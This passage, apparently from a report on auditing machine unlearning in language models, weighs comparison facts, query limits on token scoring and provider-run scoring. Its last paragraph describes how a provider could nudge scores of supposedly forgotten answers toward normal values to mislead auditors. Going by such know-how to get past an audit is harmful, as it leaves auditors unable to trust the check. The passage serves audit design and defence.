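Auditors need comparison facts as much as they need access to output probabilities, because an auditor who scored only the forgotten facts could mistake general damage to the model for a trace of those facts. Auditors would also have to make sure that the model had never seen the comparison facts. Facts about invented people are the safest choice, but invented people may differ from the real people whose data the provider deleted.

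Scoring access also carries some risk, because an auditor could rebuild the full distribution at one position by scoring every token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this would take 100,000 requests, so a limit of a few thousand would prevent it and still allow the audit. Query limits suit vetted access better than public access, where even a few requests can be too many.

The provider could also run the scoring itself and publish only the average difference between forgotten and comparison facts. This would expose even less, but outsiders would have to trust the provider's choice of facts and its measurements. If the auditor chooses the facts and keeps them secret until the test, the provider has less opportunity to adjust the scores beforehand. However, the provider still knows which data it was asked to remove, and could shift the scores of those answers towards normal values. An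 auditor would need a relearning test or access to the weights to detect this.
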